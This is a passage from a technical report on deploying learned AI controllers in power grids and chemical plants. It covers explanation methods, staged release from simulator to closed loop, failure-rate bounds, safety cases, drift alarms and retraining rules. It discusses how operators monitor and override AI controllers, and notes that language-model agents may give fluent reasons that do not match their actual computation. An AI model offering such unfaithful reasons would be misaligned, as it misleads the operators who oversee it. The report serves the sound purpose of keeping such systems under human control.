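Correlated inputs cause another problem, because the method tries combinations that may never occur on a real grid, such as a high flow with low demand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant called Causal SHAP that takes such dependencies into account. The number of combinations also doubles with each added input, reaching about a million for 20 inputs, so software has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that methods based on Shapley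 values struggle to explain why a controller chose one specific action. In the example, an operator cannot tell from the −13 and −7 why the controller lowered the output by 20 MW instead of 15.

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied attribution to a learned controller for the air compressors of a tool factory. They trained it in a simulator fitted to about two weeks of factory data. On one representative day, it would have used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. They ranked the inputs with SHAP, software that estimates Shapley values, and with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

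Both rankings mostly put air pressure first and the next demand forecast second. In one setup with three compressors, SHAP ranked the current level of one compressor above the forecast, while the gradients ranked it below. Such differences are expected because, for example, if a controller ignores a €1 change in price but responds to a €40 change, the gradient is zero and the Shapley value is not. Agreement between the methods is therefore reassuring but does not prove that the explanations are faithful to the controller.

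Bezold and colleagues also ran SHAP on a controller before it was competent, after only five rounds of training. SHAP still ranked the inputs, with the level of one compressor at the top. They conclude that such analyses are informative only for a reasonably good controller. But a strange ranking might be useful as a sign of a bad controller, if the engineer reading it knows which inputs ought to matter.

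Their simplest method may suit the approving engineer best. They held the pressure at fixed values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, swept the forecast demand from zero to far above normal, and plotted the controller's commands. The output rose with demand and jumped where the controller started another compressor, as an engineer would expect. Luo and colleagues found the fault in their chiller model in a similar way, by changing one command at a time.

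### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a change, preferably the smallest, that would have led to a different decision. Suppose the engineer keeps the price at €60, lowers the line flow in steps, and finds that the network stops reducing the battery's output at 372 MW. The explanation is then "the battery would have held its output if the line had carried 20 MW less". An operator can compare this with the flow shown on the screen, and anyone with the network can check the explanation by rerunning it at 372 MW.

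Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. "It would have cut only 6 MW had the price been €100" is just as accurate but makes the controller look much worse. If the display always shows the counterfactual about the flow, the operator will never learn that the price also mattered. Choosing the smallest change doesn't solve this, because it is unclear whether 20 MW is a smaller change than €40. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* lists the difficulty of measuring the difference between counterfactual cases as a limitation of the methods that generate them. A counterfactual can also describe an impossible grid, since the flow on one line rarely falls by 20 MW while everything else stays the same.

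Operators may prefer to ask what would have happened under a different action, such as keeping the battery at 40 MW. Answering this requires a simulator. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the simulation must also cover later steps, because each action changes the situation in which the controller chooses the next one.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, let users describe the alternative in words. They tested their system on a learned controller for four connected water tanks in simulation. If a user asks what a more conservative controller would have done, the software slows down the original one:

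new command = last new command + α · (original command − last new command)

With α = 0.5, the battery in the example would go from 40 to 30 MW in the first step instead of to 20 MW, and the line would still carry 386 MW. The software simulates both versions and shows the difference. The answer is only as accurate as the simulator, and a gate that tests discrete commands has the same limitation.

### Decision trees and readable policies

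An engineer can also record thousands of situations together with the network's commands and fit a decision tree to them. For the battery, the tree might be:

- If the flow is at most 372 MW, hold the output.
- If the flow is above 372 MW and the price is at most €80, lower the output by 20 MW.
- If the flow is above 372 MW and the price is above €80, lower the output by 6 MW.

The tree gives the right answer at 392 MW and €60, and it shows that the decision depends on price. At 376 MW, however, the network might lower the battery by only 5 MW, so the tree's answer of 20 MW would misdescribe what the network does. If the controller acts every five minutes, a tree that matches 95% of the network's decisions would still be wrong about 14 times a day. The errors would probably cluster in unusual situations, where the tree had few examples to learn from and where an investigator is most likely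 to need it.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to reroute power on the IEEE 14-bus grid by switching connections inside substations. They then fitted a decision tree to the network's choices in situations where some line carried more than 85% of its limit. The tree picked the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of the test cases and one of its top three in 99.9%. But when they checked which inputs mattered, they found that the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied on how the substations were connected. The tree therefore often predicts the network's action correctly, but an operator who read it would misunderstand why the network chose that action.

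As a controller, the tree did better than the network it imitated. It survived 59 of 100 simulated three-week periods, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for doing nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always gives the same output for the same input. The result therefore doesn't show that trees outperform well-trained networks. In one period, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

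If the plant installs the tree and discards the network, fidelity is no longer a problem, because the tree is the controller. The tree still takes some effort to read, because it has 100 possible endings and reaching one can take up to 18 questions. Dmitruka and Freivalds also built a forest of 100 larger trees that vote, with 190,628 nodes in total. The forest performed no better, and nobody could read it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step and measures performance after each step, so an engineer can see how much each simplification lowers it.

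A decision tree can also be trained directly, without first training a neural network. Vos and Verwer (2024) do this in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* and find that their trees compete well with trees copied from a network. Because this comparison is between trees, it doesn't show how much performance a plant would lose by using a tree instead of a network. There is little evidence on that loss for grids and plants. The 14-bus result is encouraging but comes from one small simulated grid.

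A readable policy for the battery could be a single formula:

reduction = max(0, (flow − 380) / 0.6)

At 392 MW, the formula gives 20 MW. The engineer can immediately see that the price doesn't affect the result. The formula can still be wrong, because the 0.6 no longer holds when a parallel line is out of service. The engineer also can't tell from reading a rule, even one as short as the PID formula, whether the whole loop will oscillate.

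### Binding constraints and shadow prices

If an optimiser makes the decision, part of the explanation comes with the answer. Suppose that energy kept in the battery can earn €45 per megawatt-hour later. Each megawatt-hour that the battery does not sell now at €60 then costs €15. The optimiser chooses the reduction *c* as follows:

minimise 15 · *c*

subject to 392 − 0.6 · *c* ≤ 380 and *c* ≥ 0

The cheapest solution is *c* = 20, which costs €300 an hour. The line's limit is a binding constraint, meaning that it rules out any cheaper solution. Its shadow price is the amount saved if the limit were 1 MW higher. With a limit of 381 MW, *c* falls to 18.3 and the cost to €275, so the shadow price is €25. An operator can read this as "the line limit forced the cut, and each extra megawatt of capacity would save €25 an hour". At a power price of €100, the optimiser would still lower the battery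 by 20 MW, and only the shadow price would change, to about €92.

This explanation is faithful because the optimiser uses the limit and the prices in this way. But a shadow price holds only for small changes. Raising the limit by 12 MW saves €300 and removes the need for any reduction, so raising it by 20 MW also saves €300, not 20 × €25 = €500. Shadow prices are much less informative about switching a line on or off, because there is no small change between the two states. They also don't explain the inputs. If a neural network forecast the later price of €45, its forecast can't be explained from the optimiser's answer, and if a stuck meter makes the line's limit appear binding when it isn't, the shadow price won't show the error.

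An operator may not know the reasons for a controller's decision even when they are available. In Chemical Processing's article, the human-factors engineer Dave Strobhar describes two operators of the same type of unit under advanced process control. When a cooling fan's belt broke, one operator knew that the program would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, adjusted the program's model by hand, and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator faced a feed cut and could say only that the control program had done it. These programs have explicit models and limits, so the second operator's problem was probably a lack of training, which a more readable algorithm would not have solved.

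### Do explanations help people catch bad actions?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance on AI as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. People rely on AI appropriately when they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Explanations given to operators should help them do this, but experiments suggest that explanations often just make people agree with the AI more.

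In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With more detailed advice and explanations, the share of trials in which they relied on it appropriately rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The score rose because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Over the whole experiment, they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. A participant who followed the AI every time would have scored 75%, more than any group, without catching a single error. A plant should therefore measure the share of bad actions its operators catch, since the overall score may not show it.

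Higher trust is not evidence of better judgement. Participants in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) trusted the AI more when it gave explanations, and their share of correct answers rose from 68% to 74%. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), explanations did not improve accuracy when people made estimates from images, and the quality of the explanations had little effect.

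Some explanations do help people find errors. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to solve mazes with an AI that was wrong on a fifth of the test questions. When the AI highlighted its path, people followed its wrong answers less often, but only in the hard mazes, probably because checking a highlighted path for walls is much easier than solving a hard maze. For the battery, a display that shows the line's flow before and after the command would be similarly easy to check. A chart of Shapley values would not be easy to check, because an operator has no independent way to tell whether a value of −13 MW is right.

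Explaining what an action is for also helps. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), which used games and online volunteers, people avoided more poor suggestions when the system named the intermediate goal behind each one. Explaining the chain of causes and effects helped less. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) tested explanations of a robot's failures. All of them helped people recognise which action had failed, but those that also described the surroundings helped them much more in finding the right remedy.

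In the experiment closest to a control room, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) told some participants in advance about a specific weakness of the AI that supported them (*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*). These participants did better than those who had not been told, especially when the AI made a mistake, and they trusted it no less after using it. A plant could easily do the same by telling its operators that the battery controller was trained with very few line outages, so they would know when to watch it more closely.

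Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect the range of options in TenneT's GridOptions to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool, but its evaluation included no poor options, so it did not test whether operators would catch one.

### What a language model's reasons are worth

A language-model agent can give reasons for a command in fluent English, but they may not match the computation behind it. The model generates them like any other text, by producing likely continuations, and nothing in that process ensures that they are accurate. People can easily mistake them for a record of what happened. Unlike reasons written after the command, reasons written beforehand may have influenced it, because the model uses its earlier text as input, but the agent might have issued the same command without them.

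Asking a language model to explain another controller is no safer. Heiko Claussen, AspenTech's chief technologist for AI, told Chemical Processing that the model would be "just making up something". AspenTech sells an adviser that answers such questions by running simulations, so he has a commercial interest in saying this. Dow tried the adviser on a couple of controllers, and its specialists felt it gave them little insight beyond what their existing tools showed.

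Kim and colleagues also limit the language model to interpreting the user's question, calling a tool that calculates attributions or counterfactuals, and putting the result into words. The 96.7% accuracy they report measures how often the model matched a question to the right tool, not whether its explanation agreed with the tool's result or with the controller.

A fluent explanation can also make people worse at judging advice. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports an experiment in which people evaluated ideas with advice from a language model. When the model added a written explanation, people were more likely to follow its recommendations to reject an idea, even when those recommendations were wrong.

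For industrial advice, *ADMITBench* (2026) recommends judging the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. An agent might correctly explain that a battery is overloading a line and then propose opening the line, which could cause a blackout. An operator who has just agreed with the diagnosis may be less critical of the proposal.

A stated reason is most useful as a prediction to test. If the agent writes that it lowered the battery because the line carried more than 380 MW, an investigator can run the agent again with flows of 392 MW and 372 MW. Each flow needs several runs because language models usually involve some randomness. If the agent lowers the battery in nine of ten runs at 392 MW and in eight of ten at 372 MW, the stated reason explains very little. The log of tool calls is stronger evidence because it shows which data the agent read and which simulations it ran before the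 command, though not how it used them. The reasons are still worth storing, since an obvious error in them, such as a reference to a line that does not exist, can lead the investigator to the fault.

### Is explanation a condition for autonomy?

Butt and Schäfer (2024), in *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, argue that explanations would help people understand and use learned controllers in energy. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, also consider explainability important for work between operators and AI, but they offer no measurements. The best argument for making explainability a condition of acting without approval is that it helps engineers correct errors. If nobody can find out why the controller made a bad decision about the battery, an engineer who retrains the controller cannot tell whether the fault is gone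 or will return in a different situation. Tests cover only some conditions, and engineers can use an understanding of the controller to predict its behaviour in the others.

The opposing argument is that nobody reads an explanation before a closed-loop action. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and reading the explanations at two minutes each would take more than nine hours. A verified limit protects the line whatever the controller's reasons were. Even a readable policy needs such limits. Dmitruka and Freivalds would not deploy their decision tree without action filters, checks for line failures and a fallback, and they want the safety constraints enforced independently of the learned model. CISA and its partner agencies also have doubts about explanation tools in operational technology. Luo and colleagues ran chillers for months on ten neural networks that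 no operator could read, with limits and a conventional controller as safeguards.

Engineers can diagnose some errors in an opaque controller. If its neural network is fixed and its inputs were stored, an engineer can repeat any decision exactly and change one input at a time, which is impossible with a human dispatcher. Al-Refai and colleagues treat the ability to reconstruct a decision as separate from interpretability. An investigator can often work without interpretability if the decision can be reconstructed.

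But limits cover only the hazards that someone thought to write down, and a controller can stay within them while relying on the wrong input. Suppose the battery's network learned to lower the output when the price falls, because low prices and high flows occurred together in the training data. This may work well for a year. If the market rules then change and the two no longer coincide, the run-time check has to correct one command after another, or the controller starts to wear out the battery with needless changes in output that break no limit. Testing each input separately before approval could have revealed the network's reliance on price.

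It therefore makes sense to require that engineers can replay and probe a controller before giving it authority, but not to require that it explain each action as it happens. In advisory mode, the person does need the controller's reasons before deciding whether to follow its advice. When a neural network will act alone, engineers can fit a decision tree to it during the same project. If the tree performs as well in the same tests, there is little reason to install the network.

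## Testing and releasing the controller in stages

Probing a controller shows how it responds to the inputs an engineer thought to try. Before it acts alone, it also has to work with real equipment, live data and the people who run the plant. Engineers therefore release it in stages. Each stage gives the controller more opportunity to do harm, but only after the previous stage has ruled out some of the ways it could cause harm.

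### Seven stages

The table lists the stages in a workable order. "Hardware in the loop" means the real control computers run the AI while a simulator replaces the process.

| Stage | What the controller does | Evidence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Controls a model of the process | Stays within limits, even with faults, outages and a deliberately wrong model |
| Past data | Computes actions for recorded situations | Sensible actions on dates kept out of training, including past disturbances |
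| Hardware in the loop | Runs on the real control equipment | Correct units and timing; limits, fallback and override all work |
| Shadow mode | Computes actions from live data that nobody carries out | An explanation for every large disagreement with the operators |
| Advisory mode | Proposes actions that operators enter by hand | Few rejected proposals, none of them dangerous, and a measurable benefit |
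| Closed loop, narrow limits | Acts alone within a small range | Few corrections by the run-time check and no unexplained fallbacks |
| Closed loop, wider limits | Acts alone within a larger range | A new hazard calculation and the same operating evidence for each increase |

In a simulator, engineers can try faults that they would never cause deliberately in a plant. They should also add errors to the simulator on purpose, because no model matches the real process exactly. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in a study with ISO New England, a US grid operator, reported in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. They trained voltage controllers on models with false line data, including one version with errors of up to 20% on every line, and tested them on the correct model. On a test grid with 200 connection points, the controllers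 still corrected the voltages, though the errors could make them less effective at reducing power losses.

Shi and colleagues also reported that one controller changed an average of about 16 transformer settings per test across 10,000 tests. When they added a reward for leaving equipment alone, the average fell to about 11. Every change wears the equipment, so a plant should set a limit on the number of changes before testing starts.

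Even a good simulator may leave out the part that fails. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes a European case in which a switch split a substation in two. Lines overloaded one after another, and the grid broke into two islands within 20 seconds. Studies tend to neglect this kind of fault because their grid models do not include the switches, and a controller trained on such a model would never have encountered it in training.

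When a controller is tested on past data, none of the test dates should appear in its training data. The team behind the Jiangsu prototype described earlier collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid, five minutes apart. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* appears to say that they made two more copies of the data, shuffled everything together, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. If so, about 96% of the test snapshots had at least one copy in the training data. Even without the copies, a random split would make the test too easy, because the grid at 12:05 looks much like the grid at 12:00. Training on November and testing on December would be fairer.

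Past data also record only what happened after the operators' actions, and splitting the data differently doesn't change this. If the AI would have opened a valve that the operator closed, the data cannot show how the level would have changed.

Engineers use hardware-in-the-loop tests to look for faults in the connections. The AI may send a command in megawatts to a battery that expects kilowatts, or take 40 seconds to answer when the network is busy. The team can also unplug a cable and time how long the fallback takes to start. They should use the slowest response in the safety calculations, because each extra minute of delay lowered the switching level by 1.5 points for the tank discussed earlier.

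Shadow mode adds live data, but the AI's errors cannot build up because the operators keep correcting the process. Suppose the tank needs a valve opening of 60% to hold its level and the AI keeps proposing 59%. This looks like near-perfect agreement in shadow mode, but if the AI controlled the valve, the level would rise by 0.1 points every five minutes and be 10 points too high after about eight hours. Engineers should therefore look for both large disagreements and small errors that always go in the same direction.

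In advisory mode, the rejected proposals are the most useful evidence. If the AI proposes an action every 15 minutes and operators reject 2% of them, it would have carried out about two bad or doubtful actions a day in closed loop, without human approval. A low rejection rate is weaker evidence, since operators can accept bad advice out of habit.

### What sends a controller back

Before each stage begins, the plant should write down the conditions for returning the controller to an earlier stage, while nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result. A dangerous proposal, an unexplained fallback or a rising number of corrections by the run-time check should each be enough to send it back.

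When a fault appears, the controller should return to the earliest stage that could have revealed it. If the controller mishandles a frozen sensor in advisory mode, it goes back to the simulator, and engineers add frozen sensors to the standard tests. If its commands arrive late, it goes back to the hardware test. If engineers always moved it back only one stage, they might repeat a test that cannot detect the fault.

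Cassiadoro and colleagues write that a new control-room tool can take many years to test and put into use, and that realistic data on adverse grid conditions are scarce. A manager may be tempted to skip stages, especially after months without a problem.

### The ENEOS column

The AI controller for the distillation column at ENEOS Materials went through most of these stages. The company makes synthetic rubber, and the column, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, distils butadiene, one of the raw materials. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, supplied the AI. The public accounts come from the two companies or from sponsored coverage. The most recent is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which was produced with Yokogawa's support. It reports a talk by an ENEOS manager, Yoshiro Sakura, at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference.

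The column can run on waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, supplemented by steam. Operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid level steady, because a fluctuating level harms the product. Rain or snow could quickly upset the balance. PID and advanced process control had not solved the problem, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Sakura said the team looked for a task like this and left alone the loops that conventional control already handled well.

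Yokogawa tested its reinforcement-learning algorithm on a small rig of three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated chemical plant in 2020. The ENEOS project began in August 2020, when the business still belonged to the chemical company JSR. The team built a simulator of the column from plant data and trained the AI on it. According to a Yokogawa press release (2022), they then checked the controller against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. They checked whether control was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the commands. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they retrained it.

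For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the accepted valve settings into the plant's main control system. The accounts do not mention a separate hardware-in-the-loop test, although this period would have revealed some of the faults such a test is meant to find.

The AI then controlled the valves without human approval for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. During that time, no operator took over and the column made no off-specification product, according to Control Global. Rule-based limits restricted the AI's commands. The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which stop equipment or keep it from starting when conditions are unsafe. Operators could switch the AI off and return to the normal control system, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned.

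The 840 hours without a takeover reflect the operators' patience as well as the AI's performance. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody seems to have forbidden them to stop it, but an operator who calls to ask first does not have a fully working override.

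After a maintenance shutdown, the AI ran for most of another year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. Sakura said in a 2026 talk that it had been in routine use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

The companies report that the AI cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The baseline is the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, not all the steam in the plant, according to a footnote in the press release from Yokogawa (2023). The saving is plausible, since the project was meant to replace steam with waste heat. But the accounts describe no test like the one on the chillers, where Luo and colleagues alternated the AI with the old controller day by day.

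The two accounts also differ on which model was running. The customer story says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. The 2023 press release says that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. Both may be true if they refer to different changes. The difference matters because the old version's 840 hours don't automatically count toward a new one.

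ENEOS chose its first task well. The AI controlled two valves, and operators could control the process by adjusting it every 15 minutes, so they had time to react to a bad command. The case gives much less support for an AI that acts within seconds or controls a hundred valves.

### Learned controllers on Chinese grids

Less has been published about power grids, and the published accounts often omit whether a person approved the AI's actions. In Jiangsu, the prototype read live data from December 2019 to January 2020 and computed voltage targets for 12 generators. It produced valid controls for 99.41% of the snapshots. At one decision every five minutes, the remaining 0.59% would mean nearly two invalid results a day. It fully corrected 1,014 of the 1,019 snapshots that had voltage violations. These results came from simulations, so the prototype was in effect running in shadow mode, with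 no actions for a person to approve. The paper describes a closed-loop pilot then under way, in which the AI would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone, but gives no results for it.

A later study comes closer to live operation. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a prototype in a provincial control centre in East China. Software checks each proposed action with a power-flow calculation before it is carried out. The controller removed all voltage violations in about 3,000 test snapshots, but sometimes needed two attempts. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a live grid the first attempt would already have moved equipment. The paper reports that the controller's actions were tested on top of the existing automatic controls, but it does not say whether the AI's commands reached the generators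 or whether a dispatcher approved them.

The clearest report of a learned controller acting on a grid comes from Xinchang, a county in Zhejiang province. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), local solar output surged on 12 June 2026 and power began to flow backwards through the network. A dispatch agent built with reinforcement learning ended the reverse flow by commanding hydropower units to stop and changing the operation of two 35 kV and three 10 kV lines. Xinhua writes that the agent responded "instantly" and adjusted the lines "automatically", which suggests a closed loop, but does not report whether a dispatcher had to confirm the commands.

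Xinhua also reports that the use of local renewable power rose by about 32% from a year earlier. Without a comparison between days with and without the agent, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the AI. Another Xinhua report, from the city of Nantong, describes AI algorithms and automatic devices that balance the load on low-voltage circuits. In a trial of almost two months, the average imbalance fell from about 76% to 20%. That report does not mention human approval either.

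In Hangzhou, also in Zhejiang, people clearly still make the decisions. *An AI dispatcher comes to Hangzhou* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026, in Chinese) describes an agent that drafts plans for relieving an overloaded substation. Dispatchers then issue the orders. According to the shift leader, they do so at least half an hour sooner than when they worked out the plan by hand. *Six State Grid Zhejiang projects join the national "AI+" energy pilot list* (Xu and Zhang, 2026, in Chinese) mentions a planned project that would cover everything from sensing to control in the grids of very large cities.

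Xinchang is therefore probably a closed-loop deployment on a local grid. None of these accounts describes one on a transmission grid, and Shi and colleagues still called the practical use of such controllers "nascent" in 2024.

### What failure-free hours prove

A member of the ENEOS plant's staff told Yokogawa that the current model's reliability was 100%. No period of operation can prove that. If failures occur at random at a steady rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is

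P(no failures) = e^(−λ*n*)

This probability falls to 5% when λ = 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound from the protection-layer example.

| Operation without a failure | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | 31 failures a year |
| 4 full years | 0.75 failures a year |
| 300,000 hours, or 34 years | 1 failure in 100,000 hours |

The figure of 31 failures a year is an upper bound on the ENEOS controller's failure rate, not an estimate of it. A controller that failed that often would still have a 5% chance of running for 840 hours without a failure, so the test cannot rule out that rate. One failure in 100,000 hours is HSE's limit for ordinary control and the threshold for SIL 1. If one failure occurs during the demonstration, the bound rises to 4.7/*n*, and the plant needs about 470,000 hours instead of 300,000 to show that the controller meets this limit.

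Counting decisions instead of hours does not lower the bound. If the AI acted every 15 minutes, it made 3,360 decisions in 840 hours, so the bound is 3/3,360 failures per decision. At 35,040 decisions a year, that is again about 31 failures a year.

The calculation assumes that the model version and the conditions stay the same, and that someone notices every failure. A test in January and February doesn't cover summer conditions. Because of shutdowns, four calendar years of use contain less than four years of operation. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. At ENEOS, there were no takeovers or bad products during the 840 hours, but the accounts include no figures on how often the rule-based limits stopped a command.

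The assumption of a steady rate is the weakest, because a controller may work perfectly until a rare event occurs. If cooling water fails once in ten years on average, there is a 67% chance that it won't fail in a given four-year period. Those four years would then provide no evidence about what the controller does without cooling water.

Stress tests can supply some of this evidence. Suppose a sensor freezes about once a year, and the controller passes 300 varied simulations of a frozen sensor. With 95% confidence, it mishandles fewer than 1% of such events, so frozen sensors should cause less than one failure in 100 years. Observing 300 real freezes would take about 300 years. The result depends on how accurate the simulator is and how closely the tests resemble real events.

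The tests also have to vary the conditions that the results are meant to cover. Shi and colleagues tested a controller on a model of the New England grid, using ten outages that it had not met in training. It corrected the voltages in one step in all 5,000 scenarios. This is strong evidence that it can handle different load patterns within those ten outages. For other outages, the test amounts to only ten trials, which would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% even if the ten had been chosen at random.

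Separate protection layers have to carry the rest of the risk. In this illustration, every failure of the AI is a harmful command, and two independent layers each fail 1 time in 100. After four full years without a failure, the highest plausible accident rate is

0.75 per year × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.000075 per year

or one accident in about 13,000 years. Proving the same figure from operation alone would take 40,000 years without a failure. After only 840 hours, the engineer could not even use this multiplication, because it is valid only for layers that have to act less than about once a year, and 31 harmful commands a year are still possible. It takes three years of failure-free operation to bring the bound down to one a year. Until then, the plant has to use the stricter hourly failure rates or assume that the AI sends harmful commands often, and design the layers accordingly.

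### The safety case

At this point, someone has to judge whether the combined evidence from simulations, operating hours, equipment tests and drills is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with one main claim and breaks it into smaller claims that people can check.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the main claim is that the AI will cause a tank to overflow no more than once in 1,000 years.

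| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI sends a harmful setpoint at most once a year | Three years of operation without one, plus stress tests | A new version of the model |
| The run-time check misses at most 1 in 10 | Tests with deliberately harmful setpoints | A sensor shared with the AI |
| The high-level shut-off fails at most 1 time in 100 | Regular tests of its sensor, logic and valve | A missed test or a modified valve |
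| The check and the shut-off fail independently | Wiring diagrams and a review of shared parts | A common power supply or network |

The claims give 1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year. If the last claim is false, the multiplication is invalid, however good the evidence for the other three, and this would not be obvious from a set of test reports.

If a technician moves a sensor after release, for example, plant staff can use the last column to see which claims need new evidence and whether the AI may keep acting without human approval in the meantime.

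The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so they may describe 840 successful hours at length and mention only briefly that nobody tested a loss of cooling water. A reviewer from outside the project should look for ways the tank could still overflow even if all the evidence is true. Public accounts of the ENEOS project describe some parts of a safety case, such as staged tests, interlocks and a plan for malfunctions, but give no failure rates for the layers and no argument that connects them.

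### Watching for drift

The safety case gradually weakens as the process drifts, even if nobody changes the AI. The plant therefore needs to keep comparing how the process behaves with the controller's predictions.

Suppose a model predicts the tank's level five minutes ahead. Its errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Then the valve wears, and the level comes out 0.2 points higher than predicted on average. An alarm on any single error above 0.6 points would need nearly four hours on average to react, because only about one reading in 44 is that high. (These figures are invented and assume independent, normally distributed errors.) A running total reacts faster:

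new total = max(0, old total + error − 0.1)

The worn valve adds an average of 0.1 to the total per reading, so an alarm set at 1.0 sounds after about ten readings, or 50 minutes. While the valve is healthy, the subtraction brings the total back towards zero. Random errors would still cause a false alarm about every three days, so a plant would set the threshold higher. Detection would then take longer, but wear usually develops over weeks anyway. A second running total can detect levels that are too low.

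If the model learns from recent data, its predictions may stay accurate while the controller compensates for a clogged outlet, so prediction errors may not reveal the problem. The plant should also track how close the valves are to their limits, how often the run-time check changes a command, and whether the benefit remains. At ENEOS, a slow rise in steam use could have been an early sign.

A drift alarm should narrow the controller's limits or return it to advisory mode until an engineer finds the cause. Retraining is sometimes the wrong response. If a valve is worn, a model retrained on the new data learns to compensate for the fault, and the valve continues to wear. Someone should fix the valve first, then check whether the old model is accurate again.

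### Retraining and other changes

When the process has really changed, the model may need new data. The Jiangsu team updated its models twice a week, and the East China study recommends daily training. Such frequent updates conflict with approving a fixed controller. If a version runs for half a week (84 hours) without a failure, we can conclude only that it fails no more than about 313 times a year, and after just one day that limit is 1,095.

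The plant could arguably approve the training procedure instead of each version, and count together the hours of all versions that come from that procedure and pass the same tests. This is reasonable as long as the versions are alike. But one week of bad sensor data can produce a version unlike the others, and a network can forget rare situations when it trains on calm ones. The earlier versions' hours are little evidence of how such a version will behave.

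A plant that wants frequent updates can let software release small ones under rules an engineer has approved. The new version must pass the full set of stress tests, and on a fixed list of situations its commands may differ from the old version's by no more than a stated amount. It then runs in shadow mode before taking over, with narrow limits at first. If it fails any test, the old version stays in service and an engineer investigates. A model that keeps learning while it controls the equipment changes without any of these checks, so it should not have this permission.

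Other changes call for different tests, and the table lists a suggested stage to restart from for each. The controller then goes through all the later stages, though some can be short if the change is small.

| Change | Restart at | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New server or network, same model | Hardware in the loop | Timing and connections may differ |
| Recalibrated sensor | Past data, converted to the new readings | The same number now means something else |
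| Retrained model, same inputs and reward | Simulator | Its behaviour may have changed anywhere |
| New inputs or a new reward | Hazard analysis, then simulator | The controller may fail in new ways |
| New pump, valve or power line | Simulator, after updating it | The old tests describe a different process |
| Wider limits | Hazard analysis, then simulator | Earlier operation never covered the new range |

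The sensor recalibration, which could have caused trouble on the chillers, is easy to miss because nobody would call it a change to the AI. Maintenance work orders therefore need a question about whether an AI controller uses the equipment, and the answer has to reach the engineer who approved the controller.

A grid operator cannot require approval when a neighbour installs its own AI, but it can ask for notice and watch the drift alarms more closely for a few weeks.

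The plant should keep the last approved version available. ENEOS staff told Yokogawa that they were building a new model and could go back to the current one if the new one did not work. That is sensible as long as the plant stays the same. If the plant installs a new valve along with the new model, the old model will not have controlled that valve either. The plant should then test both models before the column restarts, or keep the operators in charge until it has tested them.

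## Meeting laws, grid rules and safety standards

A controller that passes every test must also be legal to use. The laws and standards described here contain no general ban on AI running a grid or plant without human approval of each command. They specify who is responsible, what a company must show before start-up and who must be able to stop the controller. Many were written when controllers followed fixed rules, so it is often unclear how they apply to a neural network.

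In the European Union, the main laws are the AI Act and the Seveso III Directive on major accidents. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces a process-safety rule at chemical plants. Cybersecurity agencies, energy regulators and standards bodies also publish voluntary guidance.

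| Rules | Binding? | Can the AI act without approval? | Needed beforehand | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
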